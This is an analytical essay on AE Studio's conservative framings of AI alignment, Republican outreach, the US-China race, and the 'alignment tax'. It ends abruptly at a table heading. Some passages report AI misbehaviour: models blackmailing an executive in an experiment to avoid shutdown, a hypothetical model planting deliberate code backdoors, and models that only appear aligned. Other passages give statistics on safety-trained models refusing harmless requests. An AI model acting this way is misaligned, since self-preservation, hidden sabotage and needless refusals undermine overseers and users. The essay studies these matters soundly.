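# The conservative framings of AI alignment proposed by phgubbins and AE Studio co-authors

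## The 2024 post, its authors and its audience

On 15 November 2024, ten days after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, the user phgubbins and co-authors at the software company AE Studio published *Making a conservative case for alignment* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about the dangers of advanced AI takes place. They had spent the preceding months talking to Republican lawmakers and their staff about those dangers, and they used the post to share their arguments in the hope that others would use them too.

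Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers, its users or humanity intend. Those groups can want different things, so it often matters whose intentions a speaker has in mind. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future, and the authors fear that an unaligned AGI could cause either. A framing is a choice of which reasons and values to put first when presenting a claim to an audience. For example, a doctor might recommend the same vaccine to a parent because it protects the child and to an employer because it cuts sick days.

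The authors offer Republicans three framings. The first appeals to the wish to keep what earlier generations built. They argue that stopping AI from disempowering humanity is conservative because it protects the things people have made and value. The second appeals to national strength. They argue that America can win a race with China only if it leads in alignment as well as in capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. The third is for people who value enterprise and distrust regulation. They argue that alignment makes AI more capable and dependable, so funding it supports innovation and need not slow anything down.

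### The company behind the post

On his Effective Altruism Forum profile, phgubbins gives his name as Philip Gubbins and says he works at AE Studio. (Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of them work on AI risk.) He and his co-authors write as "we" throughout the post, so readers cannot attribute any particular claim to one of them.

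AE Studio started in 2016 as a software consultancy under Judd Rosenblatt, its chief executive. It grew without outside investors and planned to spend its profits on brain-computer interfaces, devices that read or stimulate the brain. The company hoped these would eventually make people clever enough to solve problems like alignment. As OpenAI released better GPT models in quick succession from 2022, AE Studio's staff concluded that the interfaces would probably not arrive in time, and they began working on alignment directly.

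Cameron Berg, a research scientist at AE Studio, set out the company's plan for alignment research in *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach* (Berg, 2023). "Neglected approaches" is the company's name for unusual, little-funded directions in the field. The reasoning is roughly that nobody knows which ideas will solve the problem and most of the field works on a handful of them, so a firm with its own money should try many of the others and expect most to fail. AE Studio then had about 150 staff. Only a small part of the company does this research; an outside review of alignment agendas, in its entry *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, estimates the equivalent of 15 full-time people.

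The last of the ten ideas on Berg's agenda was to lobby the government to fund alignment research. AE Studio noted at the time that members of Congress and their staff seemed to be taking the problem more seriously than many had predicted, but that naive lobbying could do real harm. The outreach to Republicans therefore grew out of a plan that was almost a year old when Trump won.

AE Studio also has a stake in how the arguments are received. The authors' clearest request to lawmakers was for a large research effort that would include neglected approaches, the kind of work AE Studio does. They acknowledge this in a footnote, saying they were at first reluctant to ask because it was their own line of business, but then took advice to be more direct. The commercial interest has since become plainer. By late 2026 AE Studio was offering alignment research to defence and intelligence agencies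 and advertising its "awardable" status on three government procurement marketplaces. The arguments may still be good, but the only accounts of those early meetings come from people who stood to gain from them.

### Why they wrote it

The authors expected the Republican party to control the government during a critical period for AGI development, and they thought that hardly anyone in the field was equipped to talk to Republicans. Fewer than 2% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers they had surveyed earlier that year identified as conservative.

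That figure comes from AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, published in May 2024. The company wrote two questionnaires, one for technical alignment researchers and one for effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. It posted both on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. People answered standard questions about personality and moral values, gave their views on controversies in their field, and then predicted what their community as a whole would say. About 125 researchers and 250 effective altruists replied. Four of the researchers and two of the effective altruists called themselves conservative, about 1.6% of all respondents.

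The other 98% identified as progressive or chose other labels, some of which they wrote in. About 80% of the effective altruists placed themselves somewhere on the progressive side, compared with only about 55% of the alignment researchers.

The number comes from a self-selected sample, in a project AE Studio called exploratory. The company donated to charity on behalf of respondents who either had current grant funding for alignment research or worked more than five hours a week on a particular cause. It gave $10,280, enough for 257 people, so roughly a third of the respondents either did not meet these criteria or named no charity. AE Studio reported that stricter filtering left the main results unchanged. One commenter, who gave up on the form because it was too long, predicted that the people who finished it would be junior and loosely attached to the field. The company replied that about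 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work, that about 75% had done it for over a year, and that the sample included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

This is a decent answer about seniority but a weaker one about politics, because the survey would miss conservatives who avoid these forums, however senior its respondents were. Even if it had missed two conservatives for every one it reached, though, their share would still be under 5%.

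Two other results from the same survey matter more to the post than the authors acknowledge. Both groups scored low on traditionalism, a scale for how much a person values social stability, authority and the customs of a community. The preservation argument appeals to similar values, so a typical alignment advocate who made it would be defending things he does not much care about himself. More than 60% of the alignment researchers also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, whereas the authors tell Republicans that a conservative approach to alignment does not require slowing down.

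The authors were also motivated by fear that the subject would become partisan. They thought the left had confused existential risk with worries about biased software, and the right was starting to dismiss all talk of safety as "woke AI". They cited a recent letter asking OpenAI about its safety procedures, which five Democrats and no Republicans had signed. In forum comments before the election, Rosenblatt had similarly worried that if Kamala Harris won, Republicans would turn against AI safety because they associated it with progressive causes. He was also "fairly confident" that most effective altruists could not model how a Republican thinks.

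One commenter thought the post would worsen the polarisation it was meant to prevent, because any mention of party or ideology invites people to pick sides. The commenter argued that a good case for alignment should work without mentioning either. The authors replied that the sides were already forming and that very few people had explained why conservatives in particular should care. The disagreement depends on how polarised the issue was by November 2024, and both the commenter and the authors had only impressions of that.

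### What the authors report from Washington

The evidence that the approach works comes from the authors' own account of their meetings. They write that over several months they built relationships with representatives on the House AI task force, senior congressional staff and researchers at influential think tanks.

They started with technical basics. Engineers can train a large AI model without being able to explain how it reaches its answers, because what it has learned is spread over billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. Scaling laws, the regular patterns in how models improve as developers add data and computing power, suggested that more capable systems were coming. The authors say that explaining these things "consistently" led to moments of alarm. They then reinforced this with examples of weak security at major AI labs and concerns about Chinese theft of intellectual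 property.

The authors held off on specific requests until listeners had absorbed the idea, and report that listeners then began proposing measures themselves. Some suggested more money for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to study and test advanced AI. Others wanted the Pentagon to help prepare for AGI. When lawmakers asked how to solve alignment, the authors proposed a joint public and private research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and found them receptive.

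An outsider can check very little of this. The authors give no count of meetings and describe none that went badly. They also had no comparison group, such as Republicans who heard the same facts without the conservative framing. They are fairly modest, calling these "early strategies" that worked better than they had expected and describing themselves as new to policy.

The lack of a comparison matters most, because several things in those meetings might have persuaded the lawmakers. They got a technical briefing, stories about poor security, a warning about China and a conservative vocabulary, all from people who presented themselves as part of the same political camp. The authors say the alarm set in during the technical explanation, which a progressive could deliver word for word, so their account is better evidence for patient briefing than for any of the three framings. The competition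 framing has slightly more support than the other two, since the authors say that themes of national security and technological supremacy were repeatedly well received.

Rosenblatt's comments from before the election suggest the same thing. After a week of meetings in Washington, he described Republican members and staff as open to the subject if someone approached them "in the right frame", but also extremely concerned by default. If they were already concerned, the framing got the authors a hearing but did not have to create that concern.

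Three months after the post, Rosenblatt (2025) reported in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* that Washington had begun to treat advanced AI as a concrete reality. He mainly credited DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had just startled American investors, and Stargate, a huge American data-centre project. He also mentioned further talks with lawmakers, again without giving numbers.

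Better evidence is scarce. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an advocate who began this kind of work in 2023 and the colleague interviewing him remark on how few public accounts of it exist. *What Washington Says About AGI* takes a more systematic approach, scoring politicians' public statements, and counts roughly 20 of the 535 voting members of Congress as taking AGI seriously. One of them, the Republican Rick Crawford of Arkansas, does not discuss existential risk and worries about losing to China. Public statements cannot show what lawmakers say in private, and the authors describe only private conversations. But a lawmaker who expresses alarm in a meeting may not take a public position, let alone vote accordingly.

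### Policymakers, not conservative voters

The post's readers were mostly the non-conservative researchers and effective altruists described in the survey. It was meant to help persuade a different group, elected Republicans in Washington and their advisers.

A commenter asked how many ordinary conservatives the authors had talked to, and said the post never mentions Christianity, which might mean they poorly understood how the median conservative sees the world. The authors replied that they had spoken with many policymakers and thinkers in Washington, that they aimed to explain alignment to those people, and that such people "are not 'median conservatives'".

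This is a sound defence of the post's scope. In their work, congressional technology aides may well care more about China and competitiveness than about scripture. But it also narrows what the authors can claim, because they have no evidence about Republican voters, and a member of Congress who is privately convinced still has to answer to those voters. The authors may also have said nothing about religion partly because they were writing on LessWrong. Another commenter recalled that the early LessWrong community was militantly atheist and thought this had kept conservatives away long before newer cultural disputes did, though others put more weight on the community's norms about transgender people's pronouns.

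Advocates who address a wider conservative public have appealed to other values. In September 2025 geoffreymiller, in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, complained that AI safety advocates lean left and neglect possible allies on the right. He argued that superhuman AI would undermine the dignity of work, through mass unemployment, and the sanctity of marriage, through artificial companions. Neither theme appears in the 2024 post. Rosenblatt has also spoken to lay conservatives, as a guest on the podcast Chicks on the Right.

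## Preserving civilization and leading China

AE Studio's *Making a conservative case for alignment* compares alignment research to the conservative habit of preserving institutions and building on them, because alignment research tries to keep new technology anchored to society's core values. For this reason, it calls keeping AI under control conservative "in the most fundamental sense".

Few people would reject this argument, but it doesn't commit anyone to much, since almost everybody opposes human extinction and the same reasoning would apply to asteroids or engineered plagues. Its main use is to make alignment look like a conservative cause. A Republican who associates AI safety with complaints about biased chatbots can come to see it as a defence of things he already cares about.

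The authors also offer Herman Kahn as a role model. Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. In the 1950s he analysed how a thermonuclear war might go and what would follow it, when most people refused to consider the subject, and he popularised the phrase "thinking the unthinkable". His example lets a hawkish listener treat an AI catastrophe as a planning problem for serious people. The authors concede that Kahn's approach appeals to liberals too, so his example offers a tone more than a conservative principle. The comparison is also limited because Kahn could plan for the aftermath of a war, whereas extinction or a permanent loss of control would leave nobody able to recover.

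One commenter, a self-described centrist who had been voting for conservatives and was a severe sceptic of "AI doom", called the authors' conclusion "completely true". In the commenter's view, conservatives oppose ill-considered changes that wreck people's lives and takeovers by outside forces, but most of them find an AI catastrophe incredibly unlikely. People feared nuclear weapons because they had seen what the weapons could do, but nobody had seen an AI do anything comparable. The commenter added that conservatives had heard the left exaggerate other dangers, such as global warming, and had learned to tune such warnings out.

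This is a good objection because it accepts the values and identifies a missing premise, that the danger is likely enough to act on. An appeal to tradition cannot establish that. But some of the evidence has changed since 2024. Mahmood (2026) wrote *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration. Mahmood points out that AI systems can now find thousands of flaws in supposedly secure software, and that companies withhold their best models from the public for this reason.

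So people can plainly use AI to do harm, but the evidence that AI might escape human control is weaker. *Off Target* (2026), by Caleb Withers and two co-authors, was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence. It describes a June 2025 experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave leading models access to a fictional firm's email. The models regularly blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. Withers and his co-authors accept that the scenario was contrived and that models have so far behaved less badly in real use.

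The preservation framing may also give lawmakers who distrust large, poorly understood changes a reasonable case for wanting AI to arrive more slowly. But phgubbins and the AE Studio co-authors tell Republicans that no slowdown is necessary, and their second framing gives them a reason to hurry.

### The argument for leading on safety

The competition framing needs more premises than the preservation framing. The authors do not number them, but they amount to these:

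1. America is racing China to build AGI.
2. An unaligned AGI would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one would.
3. Winning therefore means being first to an AGI that stays under American control and serves American interests.
4. Authoritarian leaders respond better to strength than to accommodation. The authors call this the "Pottinger Paradox", a reference to Matt Pottinger, a hawkish China adviser in Trump's first White House.
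5. Xi Jinping, China's leader, also fears losing control of AI, so an American lead on safety could influence what China does.

To support the claim about Xi, the authors mention that Henry Kissinger went to Beijing shortly before his death to warn Xi about uncontrolled AI. Xi has since said that AI will determine "the fate of all mankind" and must remain controllable, and some observers call him a "doomer". In a footnote, the authors advise taking such statements from the Chinese Communist Party "with a few grains of salt", but add that several China specialists told them Xi's concern was real.

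Without the comparison between an unaligned AGI and a Chinese one, a Republican who wants to beat China has no particular reason to spend money on alignment. The Pentagon does not seem to accept the comparison. Its January 2026 AI strategy, which CNAS quotes, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official could take misalignment seriously and still agree with that sentence if he thought a Chinese lead was more likely or worse.

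The comparison also implies that America needs Chinese developers to solve alignment too, if an unaligned AGI threatens America wherever engineers build it. The authors do not pursue this point, and an American lead does not guarantee that Chinese developers will succeed. The authors expect safe American systems to outcompete unsafe ones, but that depends on alignment making systems more useful.

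### Is China racing, and is racing safe?

The Chinese government may not be in the race that the authors describe. Chan told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). They want a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about reaching AGI, but Chan said the Chinese industry as a whole cares more about efficient models, wide adoption and robots. Four American technology companies also planned to invest $650 billion in 2026 alone, far more than the little over $53 billion that Alibaba planned across three years.

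This weakens the first premise but doesn't refute it. Beijing could change its priorities, and a private Chinese lab could pursue AGI without the state telling it to. Chan also put the best Chinese models only "several months or more" behind American ones. Still, a lawmaker who believes that China is sprinting towards AGI will probably underestimate how much time America has for safety work.

One commenter attacked the idea of racing in a comic dialogue about Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. A character called Sophistico insists that his steering is good enough to turn in time. His friend Simplicio replies that the contest will make him turn later, because at every moment he gains by going a little further, until almost no safety margin is left. The commenter later added that China had shown no interest in racing, and imagined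 the other driver asking "What race?" just before the crash.

The dialogue is a fair challenge to the plan of leading on both capabilities and safety. In a close race, a company that spends six months checking a system gives its rival six months to catch up, so both have a reason to check less. The analogy understates the danger of racing, because two cars collide only if both drivers keep going, while a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe alone.

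Another commenter expected similar trouble inside government. Members of Congress worried about safety might fund a vast AI project that ended up advancing capabilities instead because the person in charge was a hawk. The Manhattan Project, the co-authors' favourite precedent, does not help them here, since its purpose was to build the bomb.

People who dislike AI safety can also cite the race with China as a reason to oppose it. *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, a 2025 commentary for the Daily Caller News Foundation by James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigns for lower taxes, argued that licensing and oversight would hold back American companies while China surged ahead. Erwin called this "surrender". He accepted that safety should proceed "parallel to growth", which is close to what the AE Studio authors want, but he dismissed the extinction risk that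 motivates them as science fiction. A listener who accepts their premise about China but rejects their premise about unaligned AGI can easily agree with him.

Erwin would have a stronger case if safety work made America lose its lead. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander assumed for the sake of argument that there is a race, and estimated how safety rules would affect America's lead. He estimated that the testing in recent safety bills would cost a large developer about $25 million, when training its next big model might cost $25 billion or more. People at AI labs told him that the burden, including delay and added complexity, was closer to 1% of training costs. Alexander allowed another 1% for later rules. America's computing power would then fall from about 10 times China's to about 9.8 times. He argued that letting American firms sell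 advanced chips to China could reduce the advantage to about twice.

These numbers are persuasive for the laws Alexander had in mind, which mostly require companies to test their models and disclose what they find. They do not cover the cost of solving alignment, which nobody knows. Alexander equates the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If making an AGI reliably controllable took longer than that, and China did not wait, America could lose its lead.

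### Strength and negotiation

The authors' preference for strength need not rule out agreements. A commenter who supported their outreach pointed out that Ronald Reagan negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union, and that Trump's first administration helped bring about the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states. The commenter thought a Republican president could sign an AI agreement with China if it clearly served American interests and America could verify it. Another commenter thought both precedents irrelevant, because the Soviet Union Reagan dealt with was liberalising and close to collapse, and the Accords were between American partners, while China is the rival Republicans currently fear most.

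Trump himself has since tried a softer approach. Responsible Statecraft's *On China, Trump wants to be Mr. Nice Guy now* describes his remarks during and after a visit to Beijing as a major departure from the hawkish line of many of his officials. The approach seems to have gained him little. According to Brookings' *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump* (2026), Chinese leaders were still wary in September and were building up their capacity to withstand American pressure.

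That fits the Pottinger Paradox, but pressure has also had mixed results. Chan told Congress that American chip export controls had slowed Chinese AI in the short term but had also pushed Beijing into a national effort to make its own chips. He warned that the controls might speed up China's chip industry over a longer period.

After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that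 humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

The Chinese wording mildly supports the authors' reading of Xi, although a government can say such things without committing itself to anything. The talks are less informative about their strategy. Trump was courting Xi at the time, and America had not solved alignment first, so nobody has yet tried the approach the authors recommend. Chan more modestly suggested common safety protocols and channels for sharing information, partly because users can get round the safeguards of Chinese models more easily than those of American ones.

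### Who controls a controllable AI?

The authors want an AGI that is "reliably under American control", but do not say which Americans would control it. The government, the company that builds the system and the person who uses it may want different things.

The centrist commenter thought this was one of the two main obstacles to persuading conservatives, along with their doubt about the danger. In public debate, the commenter wrote, alignment seemed to mean obedience to the "very leftist companies" that make AI. A conservative would have little reason to support a technique that turns the product against him. The commenter thought that a chatbot that lectures its user instead of doing what he asked has failed at alignment, and that people in the field hardly seem to mind. The commenter also noted that the elected officials in the authors' audience would want AI aligned to the government.

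Another commenter argued that developers would find it technically easier to build an AGI that follows the instructions of one person, or of about five authorised people, than one that serves all humanity. The commenter hoped that decent people in that position would later broaden its aims. This fits poorly with the preservation framing, since a conservative who values inherited institutions partly because they divide power might not want five people instructing the most powerful machine in the world.

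In 2026 the question of control reached the courts. According to the legal blog Notice & Comment, Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on using its AI for lethal autonomous warfare and for surveillance of American citizens. In February and March, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, designated the company a supply chain risk. They ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and forbade defence contractors to do any business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's supporting record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and set the designation aside in August.

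Anthropic lost a parallel case about a designation under a different law on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026), the majority reasoned that balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility and that he had stayed within his authority. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

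At least one conservative institute, the America First Policy Institute, took the government's side. In its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company is free to criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objected to a crucial military supplier keeping control over lawful uses of its product.

Two of the appeals judges had made a related point at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". AE Studio's staff had told Republicans much the same thing to interest them in alignment research, but the judges took it as a reason to let the Pentagon distrust the vendor.

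A Claude model that observes Anthropic's limits is aligned in one ordinary sense, because it does what its developer intends, but the Pentagon objected to those limits. Better alignment research would make a model more reliably pursue the goals it is given, but it would not settle who should set those goals. The armed forces may also need different models from those companies now build. CNAS notes that developers often train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas military work can call for secrecy, deception and force.

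### Later versions of the argument

AE Studio took both framings to a national audience on 1 December 2025, when The Wall Street Journal (2025) published *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, an op-ed by the company's chief executive and a research director. Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) begin with Kahn and take from him the lesson that hoping things won't get out of control "isn't a plan". The rest is mostly about defence. They warn that an adversary could plant hidden behaviours in a military AI and trigger them later, and complain that the Pentagon is negotiating AI contracts worth up to $200 million each without a comparable investment in making the systems steerable.

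They ask the US government to fund neglected alignment research, require AI companies with major defence contracts to devote computing power to alignment, and set up research zones on federal land with alignment requirements from the start. As in 2024, the first request would benefit firms like their own.

Their evidence about China is thin. They say Beijing is moving systematically on alignment while America treats it as an afterthought, and they cite official language about "safe, reliable and controllable" AI and an $8.2 billion Chinese investment fund. But they describe it as a fund for the AI industry and do not say how much of the money, if any, goes to alignment. A one-party state can also want controllable AI mainly because it wants to control everything. Chan's testimony that Chinese models lag on basic safety features is evidence against the claim about Beijing.

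CNAS made a similar case in March 2026 without the conservative vocabulary. Withers and his co-authors recall a software error in 1991 that stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. They argue that as AI becomes more capable, a lack of trust will limit its military use more than a lack of capability, and that the advantage will go to whoever fields reliable systems. They want federal agencies to fund alignment research that commercial labs neglect. Their proposal overlaps with AE Studio's programme, but the Pentagon had worried about unreliable weapons software for decades, so the overlap is not evidence of AE Studio's influence.

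Mahmood, writing two months later, never uses the word "alignment" and rejects "safetyism" and "doomerism" outright. Mahmood warns of malfunction, theft, sabotage and the spread of weapons, and proposes remedies including independent government testing of the most advanced models and tighter export controls. Mahmood also wants Washington to make foreign adversaries prove, by technical means, that they are not using AI to threaten American lives, though China would presumably want the same proof from America.

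## Alignment as a way to make AI more useful

The alignment tax is the extra money, developer time or computing power needed to build an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one, or the performance lost by doing so. If a model scores 80 on a test of general ability before its developer trains it to behave well, and 76 afterwards, the tax is four points. The reference entry on LessWrong treats a tax of zero as the best case, because nobody would then have a reason to deploy the unaligned model. In the worst case, alignment eliminates all of the performance, and developers have to choose between an unaligned system and none.

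In September 2024, two months before the post about Republicans, AE Studio argued in *The case for a negative alignment tax* that alignment could improve a model's performance, making the alignment tax negative. If a model scores 80 and its aligned version scores 84, the tax is minus four, and even a company that cares only about performance will want the aligned version. AE Studio thought alignment researchers were more open to this idea than the field assumed. In its survey, about 65% of researchers disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research were mutually exclusive, and respondents overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capabilities work.

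phgubbins and the co-authors built their third framing on this. They thought it "quite safe to bet" that a Republican government would not tolerate a significant alignment tax, because the pull of more capable AI would be too strong. But some alignment methods improve performance, so a lawmaker who funds alignment is also funding American technology. They even hoped that people who think like Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, might pay for some of the research.

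The claim grew firmer over time. In September the authors called a negative tax "fairly speculative and optimistic". In November they argued that if alignment research makes systems more capable, then funding it strengthens American technology. By February 2025 AE Studio was advising advocates to tell Washington that "on balance, alignment is not a cost".

### RLHF as evidence

The main example phgubbins and the AE Studio co-authors give is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its initial training, a language model only continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

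According to AE Studio, researchers developed RLHF to make models less toxic and dangerous, and companies adopted it because it made the models much better at conversation and at users' tasks. GPT-4 is more useful and better behaved than the raw model underneath it. An AI company now needs RLHF to compete, whether or not it worries about existential risk.

phgubbins and the AE Studio co-authors also quote a 2022 paper in which Anthropic reported that its alignment training improved large models, and that developers could combine it with training in skills such as coding without any loss. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, did show an alignment tax, meaning that the training made them perform worse. The result is decent evidence that a negative tax in AE Studio's sense has occurred. It is weak evidence about the systems of 2026, because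 Anthropic was testing early chat assistants, before companies sold models that reason at length or work for hours as agents.

One commenter on the September post questioned where the gains came from. Raters reward helpfulness and harmlessness together, and the commenter thought capabilities would probably improve further if developers told them to reward only helpfulness. The authors replied that the difference between GPT-4 and its raw version goes far beyond whether the model uses naughty words. That is true, but measuring harmlessness training's effect on capabilities would require comparing GPT-4 with a version trained only to be helpful, and neither side had that comparison.

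The authors' other prominent example was OpenAI's o1, which they took as strong evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and performance. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI's public documentation did not confirm that the company had trained o1 that way.

### Can the tax be negative?

A long critique in the comments on *Making a conservative case for alignment* argues that a negative tax is impossible by definition. The critic takes the tax, at a given level of capability, to be the lowest cost of any aligned system minus the lowest cost of any system at all. If S is the set of all systems at that level and A is the set of aligned ones, then:

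tax = (lowest cost in A) − (lowest cost in S) ≥ 0, because A ⊆ S.

Suppose the cheapest aligned model that scores 84 costs $9 million. The cheapest model of any kind that scores 84 then costs $9 million or less, so the aligned one can't be cheaper. The alignment tax can be infinite, though, if nobody can build an aligned system at that level. The critic was not sure anyone would manage to align systems capable of causing a catastrophe on their own.

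AE Studio instead measures how one model's score changes after alignment training, and that score can go up. When commenters raised similar complaints in September, the authors replied that the discussion risked becoming a dispute about definitions. They meant that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to gain certain capabilities.

The critic is right about the term, but the authors can restate their hope without it. If an aligned system is the cheapest way to reach 84, the tax is zero and companies have no commercial reason to build anything else. An improvement from 80 to 84 after alignment training does not establish that this is the cheapest way, because the developer might have reached 84 more cheaply without that training.

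Another commenter made the more damaging point that alignment work could make AI more useful on average while a safe AI powerful enough to transform the world remained harder to build than a dangerous one. The authors agreed, and said this was why they wanted techniques strong enough to persuade developers to build the safe kind. They had already admitted that no robust techniques like this existed.

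The critic of the November post pointed to the same weakness. The post had shown that some alignment research improves capabilities, but it needed to show that this holds for a body of research that would be enough to prevent a catastrophe and that people are likely to finish in time. A technique that makes chatbots more polite and accurate may do nothing about a system that deceives its developers. None of the September replies answers this objection.

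The critic also doubted that Republicans were so inflexible, and offered odds of at least ten to one that they would accept a significant alignment tax before researchers found a negative alignment tax for the most dangerous systems. If the critic is right, advocates who promise lawmakers safety without trade-offs are making it harder to ask them to accept trade-offs later.

### Being able to behave well

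In the 2022 paper, Anthropic described aligned behaviour as "just another capability". The critic objected that a system may be able to behave well without tending to do so, just as a con man knows how an honest accountant behaves. Weak models often fail because they misunderstand what people want, so making them more capable also makes them better behaved. A much more capable system would understand what people want, and the difficulty would be getting it to act accordingly.

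A commenter on the September post gave a hypothetical example of a real alignment tax. A raw model sometimes writes professional code, but with a subtle and deliberate backdoor, while the aligned version reliably writes clumsy code with no backdoor. The raw model would score higher on a test of coding skill, even though it is dangerous.

Another commenter claimed that RLHF makes alignment worse by hiding failures. The authors called this "empirically false" for current models, since a model without such training might tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax. This is a good answer about misuse, but it does not address hidden tendencies, because human raters can reward only what they see.

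A model can therefore look aligned without being aligned. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation and safety, studies of selected models are consistent with the idea that some training changes a model's visible behaviour, such as refusals, more readily than its underlying knowledge and reasoning. These studies do not prove that good behaviour is only superficial, but a higher usefulness score cannot show whether a model is aligned or only looks aligned.

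### What safety training costs

Since 2025, researchers have measured the alignment tax in many models, including those that reason at length before answering. They have mostly studied safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and is only one part of alignment.

Safety training can greatly reduce a model's reasoning ability. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, began with a reasoning model that averaged 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and science and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions. They trained it on 1,000 examples of refusals. When the examples included long reasoning, the model's average fell to 56.3% and its rate of harmful answers fell to 30.8%. Short refusals cut the harmful rate to 0.8%, but the average fell to 32.5%, lower than the underlying model had scored before it was trained to reason. A different model lost eight points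 on the science test after training on the longer examples and became no safer.

Much of that loss seems to come from the method. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same blunt refusals but froze the original model and trained only a small addition to it. Their models became about as safe as fully retrained ones and kept nearly all of their reasoning ability. Some scored slightly lower on particular tests, while a 7-billion-parameter model improved. They suggest that refusing requires only a small, simple change, whereas full retraining disturbs much of the network unnecessarily. This is encouraging for teaching chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. But if refusing is so simple, the small loss from teaching it is little evidence of how much ability a powerful system would lose in having its goals made reliable.

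In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to eliminate the tax. Whenever a safety update would have made reasoning worse, they removed the part of the update responsible. A 7-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8, while a 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 73.4 to 73.8. The smaller model's safety score more than doubled, but it also refused 47.7% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 4.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%, still a serious nuisance for users. Sun and colleagues count only losses of reasoning as a tax and treat any gain as zero, so AE Studio's model, at 84, would have no tax under their definition.

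The results in *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) are similarly mixed. After safety training, four small models' scores on four common tests changed by between −3.7 and +3 points. All four models gained 9 to 14 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. AE Studio could fairly cite the TruthfulQA gains as evidence that alignment makes models better, but a sceptic could reply that truthfulness is part of alignment and that the other scores barely moved.

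Ordinary tests can also miss losses in helpfulness that users would notice. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) gave harmless but sensitive-sounding requests to four large models and to copies altered to stop refusing. Another AI judged which answers were more helpful. Safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in the five other languages tested than in English. Refusals explained part of the loss, but even when both versions answered, the safety-trained models tended to give less practical detail.

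These studies support AE Studio's more modest claim that making a model safer does not always make it less useful. *EvalSafetyGap* sensibly recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. But good results in this research usually show only a small loss, and clear gains in capability are much rarer. Many of the models tested are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the studies may overstate the loss if Anthropic's old finding that larger models lose less still holds.

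### Clean energy and fighter jets

AE Studio's case for a wider negative tax is a list of ten papers in an essay from February 2025. One awkward example is a paper by Lin and colleagues on reducing the alignment tax of RLHF. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), they found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Their best remedy was to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF. AE Studio itself describes the outcome as "minimal loss" rather than a gain. Another awkward example describes a way for a model to generate and refine many candidate plans. This improves its planning, but a lawmaker might reasonably question its relevance to alignment.

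The company published two versions of the essay. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* appeared on LessWrong on 22 February, and Rosenblatt published the "military-grade engineering" version on AE Studio's site three days later. Most of the text is identical, including the ten papers, but the comparisons and several caveats differ.

| | LessWrong | AE Studio's site |
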